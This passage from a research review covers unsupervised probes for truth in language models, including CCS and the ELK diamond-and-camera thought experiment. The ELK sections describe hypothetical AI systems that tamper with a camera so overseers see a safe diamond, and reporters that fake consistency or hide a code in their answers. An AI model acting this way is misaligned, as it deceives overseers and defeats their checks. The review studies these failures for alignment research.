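They also examined whether a lower loss means better features in practice. They trained 33 encoders on images with ten colours, ten shapes and ten textures. Encoders with a lower loss were better at colour and worse at shape and texture. Similarly, among seven encoders trained on photographs overlaid with digits, those with a lower loss tended to recognise the digits better and the objects worse. A researcher who chose the encoder with the lowest loss would therefore tend to choose one that was worse at recognising objects.

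Making the negative examples harder to distinguish improved the encoder's representation of shape and texture but worsened its representation of colour. Altering the embeddings during training to weaken whichever features the encoder was already using improved all three, and raised accuracy from 80.4% to 81.1% on a dataset of photographs in 100 classes. This second method helps an encoder keep more features, which is useful if someone later trains a classifier on them with labels, but it does not identify which feature matters.

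### The choice of views

In all these experiments, the choice of views determined which features the encoder could use. Using a feature that differs between two views of the same image makes the views harder to match, and a feature with the same value in every image cannot separate one image from another. The usable features are therefore those that two views share and that vary between images. The anti-collapse term only requires the encoder to use enough of them.

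Image augmentations work partly by making some features less useful for matching views of the same image. Two crops of a photograph usually have similar colours, so without further changes an encoder can match them by colour and learn little about the object. Shifting the colours at random makes this less effective. *Feature Dropout* (2022) argues that augmentations help by stopping one feature from suppressing the others. This is an alternative to the usual explanation, that they teach the encoder to produce the same embedding despite irrelevant changes.

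The negative examples matter as much as the matching pairs. In *Contrast encodes inductive bias*, Gulati and Nemenman (2026) reproduced the failure on the moving dot and, using a different architecture, in videos of a real pendulum. With fixed noise, the embeddings formed a separate cluster for each video instead of following the pendulum's angle. They then took the negative examples from other moments in the same video. Those frames shared the same background noise, so the noise could no longer distinguish them, and the probe's error fell to about that of a network trained with labels.

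This remedy depends on knowing that the background is irrelevant. Robinson and colleagues proved that when the matching pair and the negative examples all share a feature, the best encoder discards that feature. If a user wanted to know which room a video showed, taking negatives from the same video would remove that information. The method also did worst when the noise changed over about the length of a video, because the noise was then neither constant nor clearly faster than the dot. Gulati and Nemenman consider it an open question whether such learning can work without substantial domain knowledge or a compute-intensive search over ways of choosing the comparisons.

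### Have newer regularisers changed the outcome?

Sobal and colleagues acknowledged that the early experiments used toy data and only a few losses. Work from 2026 shows that the problem also occurs with SIGReg and with video of real robots.

In *MotionJEPA*, Karmann, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on simple games, including Pong, then used probes to measure how much information the embeddings contained about each part of the game. An error of 0 means perfect recovery, and 1 means the probe did no better than guessing the average.

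| Training method | Ball | Bats | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.143 | 0.093 | 0.115 |
| SIGReg, default settings | 0.999 | 1.002 | 0.003 |
| Predicting the player's action | 1.001 | 0.002 | 1.002 |
| SIGReg plus predicting visual changes | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.004 |

The embeddings had 192 dimensions and the game only six variables, so having too few dimensions was not the cause. Tuning SIGReg's settings cut the average error on Pong from 0.658 to 0.061, but on a golf game with moving obstacles only from 0.763 to 0.760. In a third game, the error for the main character fell to about 0.1 early in training and then climbed back to 1, which the training loss did not reflect.

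The last row is their method. It requires the embeddings of two consecutive frames to predict an embedding of the difference between them, so the encoder has to represent whatever changed. They also tested planning on four control tasks with a wood-texture background that stayed fixed during each attempt. The success rate was 20.4% with SIGReg, 77.2% with a term for predicting actions and 81.8% with their method.

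On DROID, a collection of robot videos recorded in many places, Zhang, Terver and colleagues found that SIGReg kept the embeddings from collapsing to a few dimensions, but plans made with them were little better than leaving the robot arm still. Good plans also required a loss term for predicting the robot's action from two consecutive embeddings. An encoder that represents only the background does badly on this term because the background rarely shows which action the robot took.

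Both successful additions provide information about which features matter. Action labels favour whatever the agent controls, which is why the second trained model in the Pong table captured the bats and lost the ball. Predicting visual changes favours whatever moves. Models built on a pretrained image encoder still need such information. In *JEPA-Bisim*, Toso, Shadunts and colleagues (2026) report that one such world model also became less reliable when backgrounds changed, and that grouping together states that lead to similar outcomes helped.

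"Slow features" only approximately describes what these models prefer. *Predictive Closure* (Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg, 2026) proves that, under a fixed limit on how much an embedding can hold, the best set of features is the one whose current values carry the most information about that same set's next values. A fixed background does well because its current state predicts its next state. But a traffic light that changes at random can also belong to the best set if its colour helps predict whether a cyclist will stop.

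Wen and colleagues' search for mutually predictable labels has a similar bias, so coherent false beliefs can score well in it, much as a fixed background does in self-supervised vision.

### The counterpart for language models

In label-free work on language models, researchers choose the views by choosing what must agree. In each case, something other than truth can satisfy the objective.

| What the objective compares | What else could satisfy it |
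|---|---|
| The two halves of a contrast pair | Whether the answer matches an opinion stated in the prompt |
| Two paraphrases of a question | A misconception that both wordings bring up |
| The verdicts of two judges | A preference or error that both judges have |

Predictability may matter here too. A language model can sometimes predict with certainty what a character in the prompt has just said about a statement, but not whether the statement is true. A confidence term penalises uncertain answers, so in such cases it would favour the character's opinion over truth, much as prediction error favours a background over an arm.

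The analogy with vision is weaker for probes than for methods that train the language model. An image encoder trained from scratch can lose the dot, in which case no later probe can recover it. CCS leaves the language model unchanged, so a probe that follows the wrong feature does not remove truth from the activations, and a probe trained on gold labels may still find it. Consistency rewards change the model, which makes them more like the image experiments.

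The larger difference is that researchers can change a known nuisance in an image, such as colour, while leaving the object alone, whereas in text this works only for some nuisances. If a prompt contains Alice's opinion, a researcher can write two versions in which Alice takes opposite sides and require the same answer to both, which excludes a probe that follows Alice. But no such edit exists for what most readers would say about a question, because that depends on the question itself. To separate most readers' answers from the truth, a researcher needs questions that most readers get wrong, and can identify those only by knowing some of the right answers.

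## Which features of a language model obey the same logic as truth?

A language model learns to predict text that people wrote, and what people write depends on what they believe. Information about their beliefs therefore improves the predictions. Beliefs also obey much of the logic that truth obeys, so a probe can track beliefs instead of truth and still satisfy the same constraints.

### Why predicting text involves beliefs

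In a novel, a detective might believe that the heir has drowned when the heir is alive. A model needs information about that false belief to predict the detective's next line well, and it may need the fact to predict the narrator's. Information about which party a columnist supports, or that a user has just called Sydney the capital of Australia, also helps a model predict what comes next. Farquhar and colleagues expect features for the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people to help predict internet text.

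Burns (2022) argues in *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" Fits into a Broader Alignment Scheme* that working out whether a passage is true also helps a model predict what comes next, because accurate text tends to continue accurately. Burns imagines a prompt that lists questions no human can answer, each followed by the right answer. A sufficiently capable model should continue the list with more right answers.

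But Burns guessed that the models of 2022 represented only something like "what a human would say is true", and that a separate feature for the model's own view would appear in superhuman models. A commenter asked whether a model would ever need more than the worldview of the most accurate authors. Burns thought it probably wouldn't by default in many settings, but expected the truth to improve predictions in at least some.

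### Characters, stated opinions and human answers

These arguments give a reason to expect several truth-like features, though not proof that a probe can find them. Three kinds matter most here.

| What the feature follows | Rules it obeys | Where it departs from truth |
|---|---|---|
| A simulated character's beliefs | Negation, and the other rules if the character reasons well | The character's mistakes and whatever follows from them |
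| An opinion stated in the prompt | Negation, on the question the opinion is about | Questions on which the stated opinion is wrong |
| The predicted human answer | Negation, and the other rules as far as people follow them | Questions on which people lack evidence or misread it |

A coherent character's errors may all come from one premise. For example, a medieval astronomer who believes the Earth stands still may be right about most other things, including that the Moon is nearer than the Sun.

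Farquhar and colleagues trained probes that appeared to follow the opinion about film reviews that a character, Alice, stated in the prompt. They point out that the probes may have followed a simpler feature, whether the word for Alice's opinion ("positive" or "negative") matched the word in the proposed answer. Both features obey the rule for negation.

A conjunction could distinguish Alice's beliefs from a feature that only matches words. If Alice likes one film and dislikes another, her beliefs imply that "both reviews are positive" is false, but the word-matching feature has no single word to compare. Richer logical constraints would therefore rule out the word-matching feature but not Alice's beliefs.

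The predicted human answer is the most difficult of the three, because no edit to the prompt can remove it.

### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, is the fullest analysis of this case and predates CCS by a year. It describes an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond. The system's predictor takes a camera's footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs the video the camera would then record. The system searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people.

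Some of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond after a robber has left with the real one. The predicted video would look perfect, but to predict it correctly, the predictor has to take the tampering into account, so its internal calculations must contain information about the tampering.

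To extract this information, developers could add a reporter, an extra output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They would train it on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers correctly in complicated ones.

Christiano and colleagues explain how this could fail by assuming that the predictor and the human both reason with a Bayes net, a network in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables with arrows pointing to it. The same training could then produce either of two different reporters.

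The **direct translator** converts the predictor's variables into the human's. The predictor might have a variable for the contents of each point in space, while the human has one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The direct translator finds the point where the predictor places the diamond and reports the matching value.

The **human simulator** uses only the actions and the predicted video. It works out what a person who saw them would conclude, and gives that as its answer.

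| What happens | What the video shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? | Can people label it reliably? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | A diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes it in full view | An empty pedestal | No | No | Yes |
| A robber tampers with the camera, then takes it | A diamond | No | Yes | No |

The training data contain only situations that people can label reliably. The human simulator and the direct translator give the same answers there, so they have the same loss, and adding more labels of the same kind would not change that. If some labels are wrong, training favours the human simulator. With 50 human errors among 10,000 labels, a perfect human simulator matches all 10,000, while a direct translator that is always right matches 9,950.

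The rule behind CCS does not distinguish the two reporters either, because in all three situations each can answer "Is the diamond missing?" with the opposite of its answer in the table.

### Checking consistency across situations

Christiano and colleagues therefore considered checks that compare a reporter's answers across many situations. Suppose two situations involve almost the same actions, but the tampering is obvious on video in only one. A reporter that mentions tampering only in that one is probably a human simulator.

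They also give a subtler example. A robber will steal the diamond unless the system stops the theft. Over some range of situations, the system stops the robber 1% of the time and tampers with the camera 1% of the time, so the diamond looks safe in about 2% of cases. Some action sequences repeatedly access one location in the computer's memory. The predictor has learned that this can corrupt the camera, so it assigns tampering a probability of 49% for those sequences. A person sees no connection between the memory access and the camera, and still puts the probability of tampering at 1%.

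In these cases, the diamond looks safe about half the time. The person considers the two explanations, a successful defence and tampering, equally likely. The human simulator therefore reports each in about 25% of cases, but hardly ever both. If the two reports were independent, it would give both in about 6% of cases (0.25 × 0.25). The direct translator reports tampering in 49% of cases, a successful defence in 1%, and both in about 0.5%, as expected if the reports are independent.

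The human simulator's answers therefore have a strong negative correlation that comes from the person's reasoning, not from the vault. Penalising these correlations would favour the direct translator. More generally, a human simulator treats each situation separately. If researchers chose the comparisons at random, the simulator might have to consider a huge number of other situations before each answer, and answering honestly could become the easiest way to pass them.

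### The counterexample

A reporter can learn to pass the checks without becoming honest. Christiano and colleagues describe one that starts with the human simulator's answers and searches for correlations that would look suspicious. It then changes the answers to cancel those correlations while keeping the answers compatible with the video.

This reporter needs information about where the person's expectations are wrong to make the right adjustments. It could get that information by running the predictor on many situations, but this might take more computation than honest translation. Running a model of intermediate size instead would take less. Suppose the human's network has N variables, the intermediate model 2N and the predictor 10¹²N. Evaluating every variable in the intermediate model a million times takes 2 × 10⁶N evaluations, 1/500,000 as many as evaluating every variable in the predictor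 once.

The intermediate model would miss some of the person's errors, so the dishonest reporter might do slightly worse on consistency. It could still win if it were simpler or faster, because training minimises the sum of all the penalties. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Reporter | Consistency penalty | Computation penalty | Total | Total with consistency counted five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
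| Direct translator | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Dishonest reporter | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.17 |

Giving consistency more weight reverses the result here, but this works only if the honest reporter has the lower consistency penalty. It may not, because people are wrong about some correlations in the world. A dishonest reporter can be built to match these mistaken expectations, which an honest reporter will violate.

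Christiano and colleagues suspect that some dishonest strategy always exists, since otherwise the checks alone would determine the truth. They are less sure that it would always take little computation, and they think some consistency check may well give honest translation a large computational advantage. They want a method that works however the predictor happens to reason, so they reject a proposal after finding a single plausible failure. The counterexample shows that consistency checks offer no guarantee, but it is weak evidence of how often they would fail in practice.

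Christiano and colleagues were most interested in examining *why* a reporter is consistent. Suppose its answers imply that a diamond in the room after ten minutes is usually there after eleven. The direct translator might give such answers because the predictor strongly connects its variables for those two moments. The human simulator gives them because it searches for explanations that a person would find coherent. However, they had no precise definition of a "reason" and did not know how to turn the idea into an algorithm.

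### Can a reward for varied answers help?

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new solutions to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) and received 197 proposals. *ELK prize results* describes one family of proposals that resembles an anti-collapse remedy. If the diamond is safe in one situation and missing in another, but the videos are identical, the human simulator must give the same answers in both, while the direct translator can give different ones. These proposals therefore rewarded reporters whose answers varied more.

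A human simulator can obtain this reward by listing the situations that a person would consider compatible with the video and describing one at random, using details of the predictor's internal state to make the random choice. Its answers then vary with the predictor's state and each description is coherent, but the variation is unrelated to where the diamond is.

Other proposals rewarded answers that help a second AI system with a task, such as reconstructing the predictor's internal state. A reporter could exploit this reward by using its answers as a code. Some proposals made such a code harder to construct by adding consistency constraints, which prevent the reporter from inventing each answer separately. But the constraints do not determine every answer. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of events on the far side of the Moon, which have no bearing on any other answer. Researchers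 could avoid such irrelevant questions, but whenever tampering is possible, the video also leaves relevant facts undetermined, including whether tampering took place.

### Few truth-like features or many?

Burns accepted that CCS might find "what a human would say", but hoped that a model would consistently represent only a few truth-like features. Representing whether a statement is true and whether a human would believe it might be useful to a model, but representing whether Bill Gates would believe it is seldom useful unless the prompt calls for it. If there are only a few such features, researchers could find them all and choose among them. Burns expected this choice to take one to three bits of information (two to eight candidates) and thought even ten bits (1,024 candidates) would be manageable.

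Burns also suggested a way to choose without labels. On questions too hard for any human, the predicted human answer should be close to 50/50, while a superhuman model's own view should be confident. A commenter objected that people can be confidently wrong when they think they have seen all the evidence, as with the tampered camera. Burns replied that researchers could choose questions on which people have no real opinion. Such questions might separate a human's view from the model's, but they would not rule out a fictional superhuman character with confident false beliefs.

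In *My Reservations About Discovering Latent Knowledge*, Huben (2022) expected hundreds of truth-like features. Language models are good at role-play, so they could represent what a superhuman anarcho-syndicalist or a superhuman liberal would believe. These features would disagree in complicated, overlapping ways, and the majority might be wrong. Farquhar and colleagues also reject the idea that there will be few such features, because models can represent many features at once.

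If the question is only how many features there are, the disagreement is smaller than it looks, because choosing one of 300 candidates takes about eight bits, which is within Burns's limit. Finding all the candidates and deciding which one represents truth are harder problems.

Burns proposed to find features that obey the same logic as truth by searching for one with a low CCS loss, then for another that is uncorrelated with it, and so on. This could miss truth. Suppose the first search finds the beliefs of a well-informed person who is right about 95% of a balanced set of questions, with errors split evenly between "yes" and "no". The correlation between these beliefs and truth is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, so the second search would exclude truth because it requires a correlation of zero.

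A commenter on Burns's post argued that the number of features that obey the same logic as truth could be exponential. If the activations had one dimension per fact, a linear probe could produce any labelling of the facts by giving each dimension a positive or negative weight. The commenter thought this encoding was unlikely, but expected real models to encode groups of facts, such as those that Democrats accept and Republicans reject. Twenty such groups would allow about a million combinations.

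Another commenter replied that a model cannot compute exponentially many features because it has a limited number of parameters. But the original argument counted directions that satisfy CCS, not features that the model computes. The number of directions is larger, and it matters for an unsupervised probe because the CCS loss accepts any suitable direction, whether or not the model uses it. These combinations could also give consistent answers to new questions if the model encodes each group in the same way throughout.

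Rules for conjunctions would exclude many of these features. The conjunction of a true statement and a false one from the same group is false. A probe that reverses all three labels would label the conjunction true and one of its parts false, which breaks the rules. The features that remain are mostly whole systems of belief, so the dispute is about how many of these systems are coherent.

Huben acknowledged that a model's own knowledge might give a stronger signal than other features that obey the same logic, and asked for experiments to test this. In 2026, Anthropic's alignment blog still treated salient features other than truth as a challenge for unsupervised methods.

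### Real people and ideal reasoners

Human beliefs are often incoherent, so strict logical rules might exclude the predicted human answer. This is especially plausible if the feature represents what most people would say. Suppose three people are asked about a suspect, and each of them is perfectly consistent:

| | The suspect had a key | The suspect was in town | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
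| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cleo | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority can accept each of two statements but reject their conjunction. The majority view still obeys CCS's rule for negation, so detecting this inconsistency would require additional rules, such as one for conjunction.

One commenter on Burns's post proposed using such rules to identify a superhuman model's own view. If more intelligent systems are more consistent, the model's beliefs should fit together better than a simulated human's. A model might also use less computation to remove contradictions from imaginary worlds, much as people find it easier to be consistent when telling the truth than when lying.

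But a model's beliefs may be incoherent too. *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that the training text comes from many sources and is generally incoherent. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) proposes training several probes on many related statements, partly because a model's beliefs may come from internal heuristics that sometimes conflict. If the probes still disagree after training, the model may have no beliefs about those statements, or the probes may have missed the right heuristics. A test that allows no contradictions could therefore exclude the model's view along with the human's, while a looser test could admit both.

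The more serious difficulty is that a model may represent an idealised human. Christiano and colleagues reached this case by trying to improve the labels. They imagined an operator who deliberately tampers with the camera and then labels the result. Suppose people could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator exploits one of them, while an observer happens to consider only three others and notices nothing. A reporter that imitates the observer gets the label wrong.

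A reporter that imitates an ideal observer would answer correctly, because it would check all 100 weaknesses. It would also be more coherent than a real person, since it applies the laws of probability correctly to everything people understand. But it would still miss an attack based on a fact about transistors that no human knows. If AI assistants taught people that fact, the reporter could imitate someone who understands it, and would then fail only on attacks that even this person could not understand.

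Stricter logical tests are therefore best at ruling out features that track ordinary people's beliefs, because those beliefs contain contradictions that a researcher can find. The hardest features to rule out are those that track the beliefs of an ideal, well-informed human, which are coherent and differ from the truth only on questions that human knowledge can't settle. People would most need a model to answer honestly on those questions.

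Another commenter on Burns's post defended probes by arguing that simulating an ideal human is much harder than reading off the truth. The commenter reasoned that a linear probe can find truth if the model encodes it along a single direction, but is too simple to calculate what would look true to a person. The commenter thought honest answers would probably remain the simpler option for at least some time after models surpass humans. Burns put the chance at 75–80%, partly because developers might be able to modify a model to make this true.

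This answer assumes that the probe has to do the simulation itself. A language model already predicts human text, so it may have computed what a human would say before the probe reads its activations. Burns suspected that current models encode this feature along a roughly linear direction. If so, a probe can find it as easily as truth. Christiano and colleagues also noted that a reporter could reuse the predictor's model of people. They set this case aside because they saw a reporter that does all its own simulation as a more general problem.

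### Why coherence alone cannot identify truth

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) argue on conceptual grounds that existing probes are unlikely to find a language model's beliefs, even if it has any. They also argue that consistency alone cannot guarantee that a probe has identified truth.

Beliefs can become false without becoming less coherent, because their truth depends on the world and their coherence depends only on how they relate to one another. Suppose a guard believes that a diamond is in a vault and has a coherent set of beliefs about the locks, the camera and the night's visitors. At midnight a robber removes the diamond without leaving a trace. The guard's beliefs don't change, so they are exactly as coherent as before, but at least one of them is now false.

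Levinstein and Herrmann object to inferring that a feature tracks truth because it is coherent, but they leave open whether language models have beliefs. The forum version of their paper, *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, rejects arguments that such beliefs are impossible. It says that systems will often need to track the truth to achieve other goals, and that whether language models do so is largely an empirical question.

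*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) therefore lists coherence as only one of four criteria for a belief, along with accuracy, uniformity across subjects, and use by the model. Accuracy connects the feature to the world, but researchers can measure it only on questions whose answers they know, and a good human simulator would be accurate on those too.

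## What do unsupervised probes find when truth competes with another feature?

Unsupervised probes tend to find whichever feature most strongly separates the two halves of the contrast pairs. On many datasets that feature is truth. But when Farquhar and colleagues added a random word or a character's opinion to the prompts, many probes tracked the added feature. The experiments showed that training can find such probes, which the paper's theorems had only proved to exist.

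### Random words and Alice's opinion

The experiments used three language models: Chinchilla-70B, T5-11B, and T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5-11B further trained to follow instructions. For each task, the researchers trained 50 CCS probes that differed only in their random starting values. They reported results for all 50, whereas Burns and colleagues had reported results only for the probe with the lowest loss.

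They also tried two methods that don't use logical consistency and instead work with the difference between the activations of the two halves of each pair. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which these differences vary most and answers each question by the sign of its difference along that direction. K-means sorts the differences into two clusters. For comparison, they trained another probe on gold labels.

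The first task was classifying film reviews as positive or negative, and all the unsupervised methods did well with an ordinary prompt. The researchers then ended a random half of the prompts with "Banana" and the other half with "Shed". With Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing. PCA and k-means sorted the prompts by the added word instead, and many of the CCS probes identified the word with 100% accuracy. The probe trained on gold labels still classified the reviews well, so the activations still contained information about their sentiment.

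In the second experiment, the prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies. It gave the review, then a randomly chosen opinion of it from Alice, and then asked the model to judge the review's sentiment. The unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the review's sentiment poorly.

This prompt states that everyone copies Alice, so a language model should predict that the next opinion will match hers, which makes the result less surprising. The researchers' caveat about matching words also applies, so the result does not establish that the probes found Alice's beliefs.

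The task in the third experiment was to choose which of two topics, such as "company" or "album", fitted a short text. Alice gave no opinion about that text, but the prompt included three worked examples, and she chose the wrong topic in the two about companies. The prompt also described her as an anti-capitalist who avoids saying "company". Half of the test texts were about companies, and on these almost half of the CCS probes trained on Chinchilla gave the answer Alice would give. The same probes did relatively well on other topics. PCA and k-means mostly chose the right topic throughout.

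Word matching cannot explain this result, because the prompt contains no opinion for the answer to match. But the probes may not have followed Alice's beliefs either, since she avoids the word "company" for political reasons and may well know the right topic. The test text also ends by stating which topic Alice chooses. When the text is about a company, that statement is literally true if it names the wrong topic, so a probe that tracked the truth of the final sentence would also appear to follow Alice.

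The effects varied across models:

| Change to the prompt | Chinchilla-70B | T5-11B | T5-FLAN-XXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word, film reviews | Methods often follow the word | Similar, with lower accuracy | More resistant, but some CCS probes follow the word |
| Alice's stated opinion | Methods follow Alice after one mention | Methods follow Alice after one mention | Methods often follow Alice, but only after several mentions |
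| Alice's implied dislike of companies | Almost half of CCS probes follow Alice | Probes mostly detect whether the topic is a company | Probes choose the right topic |

Farquhar and colleagues suspect that instruction training made T5-FLAN-XXL more robust. The random word also did not mislead PCA and k-means when Chinchilla had to choose between two topics. In that task, the correct choice stood out more in the activations than the random word did.

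*Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) reports a later, failed attempt to repeat the company experiment on three smaller models. With Mistral-7B, most CCS probes chose the right topic and none consistently gave Alice's answer. The model's answers did follow Alice, however. When the researchers asked Mistral-7B directly, its accuracy on company texts fell from 96% to 39% after they added the biased examples. In this case, the probes were a better guide to the topic than the model's output.

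Laurito and colleagues think model size most likely explains the difference, because Alice's bias was not salient in Mistral-7B's activations. Stated opinions also had a weaker effect in their experiments than in those of Farquhar and colleagues. The experiments therefore show that a character can mislead a probe, but not that this happens reliably across models.

### Ordinary changes in wording

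Farquhar and colleagues also tested prompts that contained no deliberate distraction. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and asked whether a proposed answer was true. One prompt contained only the question, another added an instruction to interpret questions literally and avoid common myths, and a third attributed the same instruction to a Professor Smith.

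With Chinchilla, the plain prompt gave the worst accuracy, especially for PCA and k-means. The other models showed less regular differences, and probes on T5-11B mostly performed at chance. The researchers argue that a method that detected truth should not depend on an instruction to be literal, since the facts are the same under every prompt.

Laurito and colleagues considered many questions in TruthfulQA ambiguous, and their results on that dataset varied too much to support a conclusion. They therefore repeated the experiment using Mistral-7B on CommonClaim, another collection of true and false statements.

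| Method | Plain prompt | Literal instruction | Professor Smith |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 66% | 79% | 79% |
| CCS | 66% | 73% | 76% |
| Probe trained on gold labels | 81% | 81% | 81% |

The last row shows that a probe trained with labels could recover the answers equally well from all three prompts, so the instructions made existing information about truth easier for an unsupervised method to find rather than adding usable information. Researchers therefore have a practical reason to try several prompts, but they need labels or other evidence of accuracy to choose the best one.

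Irrelevant nearby text can also affect a probe. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, placed a premise before each statement. A relevant premise should change the statement's probability, while an unrelated sentence or a string of random characters should not. They found that all kinds of probes responded to both relevant and irrelevant context. Two of their four methods used gold labels, so supervision on ordinary examples did not remove this sensitivity.

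### How the methods choose a direction

CCS and PCA often make the same predictions, even though PCA ignores logical consistency. If two methods were each right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, they would agree on 68% of questions (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods agreed more than this kind of baseline predicts in every case. The extra agreement alone is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because some questions may be difficult for any method. They also cite a calculation by Scott Emmons that PCA was about 97–98% as effective as CCS in the original experiments.

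Laurito and colleagues explain the similarity with a short calculation. Take any direction in the activations, and let a be the position of the "yes" half of a pair along it and b the position of the "no" half. Normalisation gives both a and b an average of zero, so the variance of their difference is:

Var(a − b) = average of a² + average of b² − 2 × average of ab

The first two terms are large when the halves lie far from zero, which the CCS confidence term also favours. The last term raises the total when the halves have opposite signs, which the consistency term favours. PCA maximises the sum, so it favours roughly the same properties as CCS.

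Suppose truth places the halves of each pair at +1 and −1 along one direction, while Alice's opinion places them at +3 and −3 along another. The variance of the difference between halves is 4 for truth and 36 for the opinion, so PCA's top component is the opinion direction. A CCS probe with weights of length 1 would have a loss of about 0.07 along the truth direction and 0.002 along the opinion direction. Tripling the weights would give the same 0.002 loss along the truth direction, but training can reduce the loss more easily along the opinion direction.

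This does not yet explain the random word, which is the same in both halves of a pair and so cancels when PCA subtracts one from the other. Laurito and colleagues propose that the model also encodes a combination of the word and the answer. Write "yes" and "Banana" as +1, "no" and "Shed" as −1, and let the combination be their product:

| Added word | "Yes" half | "No" half | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
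| Banana | +1 | −1 | +2 |
| Shed | −1 | +1 | −2 |

This feature averages zero across the two words in both the "yes" halves and the "no" halves, so normalisation subtracts nothing from it, and the difference between the halves still shows which word is present. Truth survives normalisation for the same reason, since it depends on whether the stated answer matches the correct one. A normalisation step that removed every feature combining the stated answer with another variable in this way would also remove truth.

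In their analysis of contrastive eigenproblems, Schouten and Bloem describe more precisely what CCS looks for. They start from the observation that two halves can cancel along a direction simply because nothing varies there. What matters is how well they cancel relative to how much they vary. Their score for a direction is the variance of the differences minus the total variance of the two halves. For a single pair, this is:

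(a − b)² − (a² + b²) = −2ab

The score is highest when both halves lie far from zero on opposite sides. Three pairs of positions show how it differs from PCA:

| a | b | PCA score, (a − b)² | Relative score, −2ab | CCS consistency loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2 | 16 | 8 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | −8 | 0.58 |

PCA gives the first two pairs the same score, although only the first has opposite halves. The relative score and the consistency loss both favour the first pair.

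For a whole dataset, the directions are the eigenvectors of the matrix −(X⁺ᵀX⁻ + X⁻ᵀX⁺), where the rows of X⁺ and X⁻ are the normalised activations of the "yes" and "no" halves. Each eigenvalue is the score of its direction. This calculation needs no random initialisation. On datasets where all CCS probes reached similar accuracy, the top eigenvector matched that accuracy almost exactly, which supports the view that CCS searches for relative contrast.

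The score is still higher for more salient features. In the earlier example, it is 2 for truth and 18 for Alice's opinion. Schouten and Bloem also tested a version that divides by the total variance instead of subtracting it. In this example, that version removes the preference for salience by giving truth and the opinion the same score, because the halves cancel perfectly along both directions.

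Their results also suggest that the consistency term can matter. In some tests on Llama-2-7b, they read the activations at the full stop after the answer instead of at the answer itself. PCA then often missed truth where CCS found it, even though no distraction had been inserted.

| Dataset and position | First PCA direction | Most accurate of the first five | Median CCS probe |
|---|---|---|---|
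| City locations, full stop | 51% | 97% (second) | 98% |
| Amazon reviews, full stop | 53% | 92% (second) | 93% |
| Comparisons, full stop | 56% | 94% (fourth) | 92% |
| COPA, answer | 54% | 71% (second) | 55% |

On the first three datasets, the two halves of a pair probably did not reliably oppose each other along the direction of greatest variance, so CCS could reject that direction. On COPA, the main feature competing with truth was the pleasantness of the answer, which did differ between the halves. For example, one question asked what happened after a host served dinner, and the choices were that the guests went hungry or that they were gracious. CCS could not reject pleasantness on the same grounds, and its median accuracy was close to chance.

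Schouten and Bloem suggest using the eigenvalues as a warning that features may be competing. One eigenvalue was much larger than the rest on the Amazon reviews, while two stood out on COPA. CCS was less reliable on datasets where the eigenvalues were more similar in size. Even when one feature dominates, the eigenvalues cannot confirm that it is truth, because a sufficiently salient opinion would produce the same pattern.

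### Several probes with high accuracy

A probe may also be one of many that classify the known examples well. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger (2023) trained a CCS probe, then trained another whose direction had to be perpendicular to the first, and continued for 20 rounds. Average accuracy fell only slightly. On UnifiedQA, it fell from 92% for the first probe to 91% for the second.

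Roger concluded that there were at least 20 candidate directions for the model's beliefs. Many combinations of these directions also had low loss and high accuracy, so Roger estimated that choosing the right one would take at least 20 bits of information. Burns had hoped that a few bits would be enough.

But different directions can correspond to the same belief. Suppose 20 activations all contain the same signal plus a little separate noise. Each would work as a probe, and the 20 directions would be perpendicular but give almost the same answers. The first two probes on UnifiedQA were 92% and 91% accurate, so they could disagree on at most 17% of the questions. One of the researchers who developed CCS made a similar point in reply to Roger, asking how many of the directions sorted statements differently.

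Roger found one direction whose removal reduced both CCS and supervised probes to chance accuracy. It runs from the average activation of false statements to the average activation of true ones, so finding it requires labels. A commenter on Roger's post showed with artificial data that removing such a direction can have this effect even when two separate dimensions each predict the label. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether the model has one representation of truth or many.

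Roger also tested untrained probes. On some easy datasets, these random directions averaged 75% accuracy, partly because researchers using CCS reverse all the answers when accuracy is below 50%, so a random direction cannot score worse than chance. Trained probes did clearly better, and a CCS researcher replied that going from 75% to 95% accuracy removes four-fifths of the errors. But comparing trained probes with a 50% baseline still overstates how much the CCS loss contributes.

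Accurate probes sometimes had a high loss on new questions, above the 0.2 that a probe would get by giving every text a probability of 0.4. For example, a probe might assign 0.95 to the "yes" half of a pair and 0.60 to the "no" half, for a loss of 0.66. These probabilities are inconsistent, but the probe still answers "yes" and may be right. Roger took this as evidence that CCS succeeds because it finds a useful region of the activations, rather than because its probes are logically consistent on new questions.

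### Salient features in newer tests

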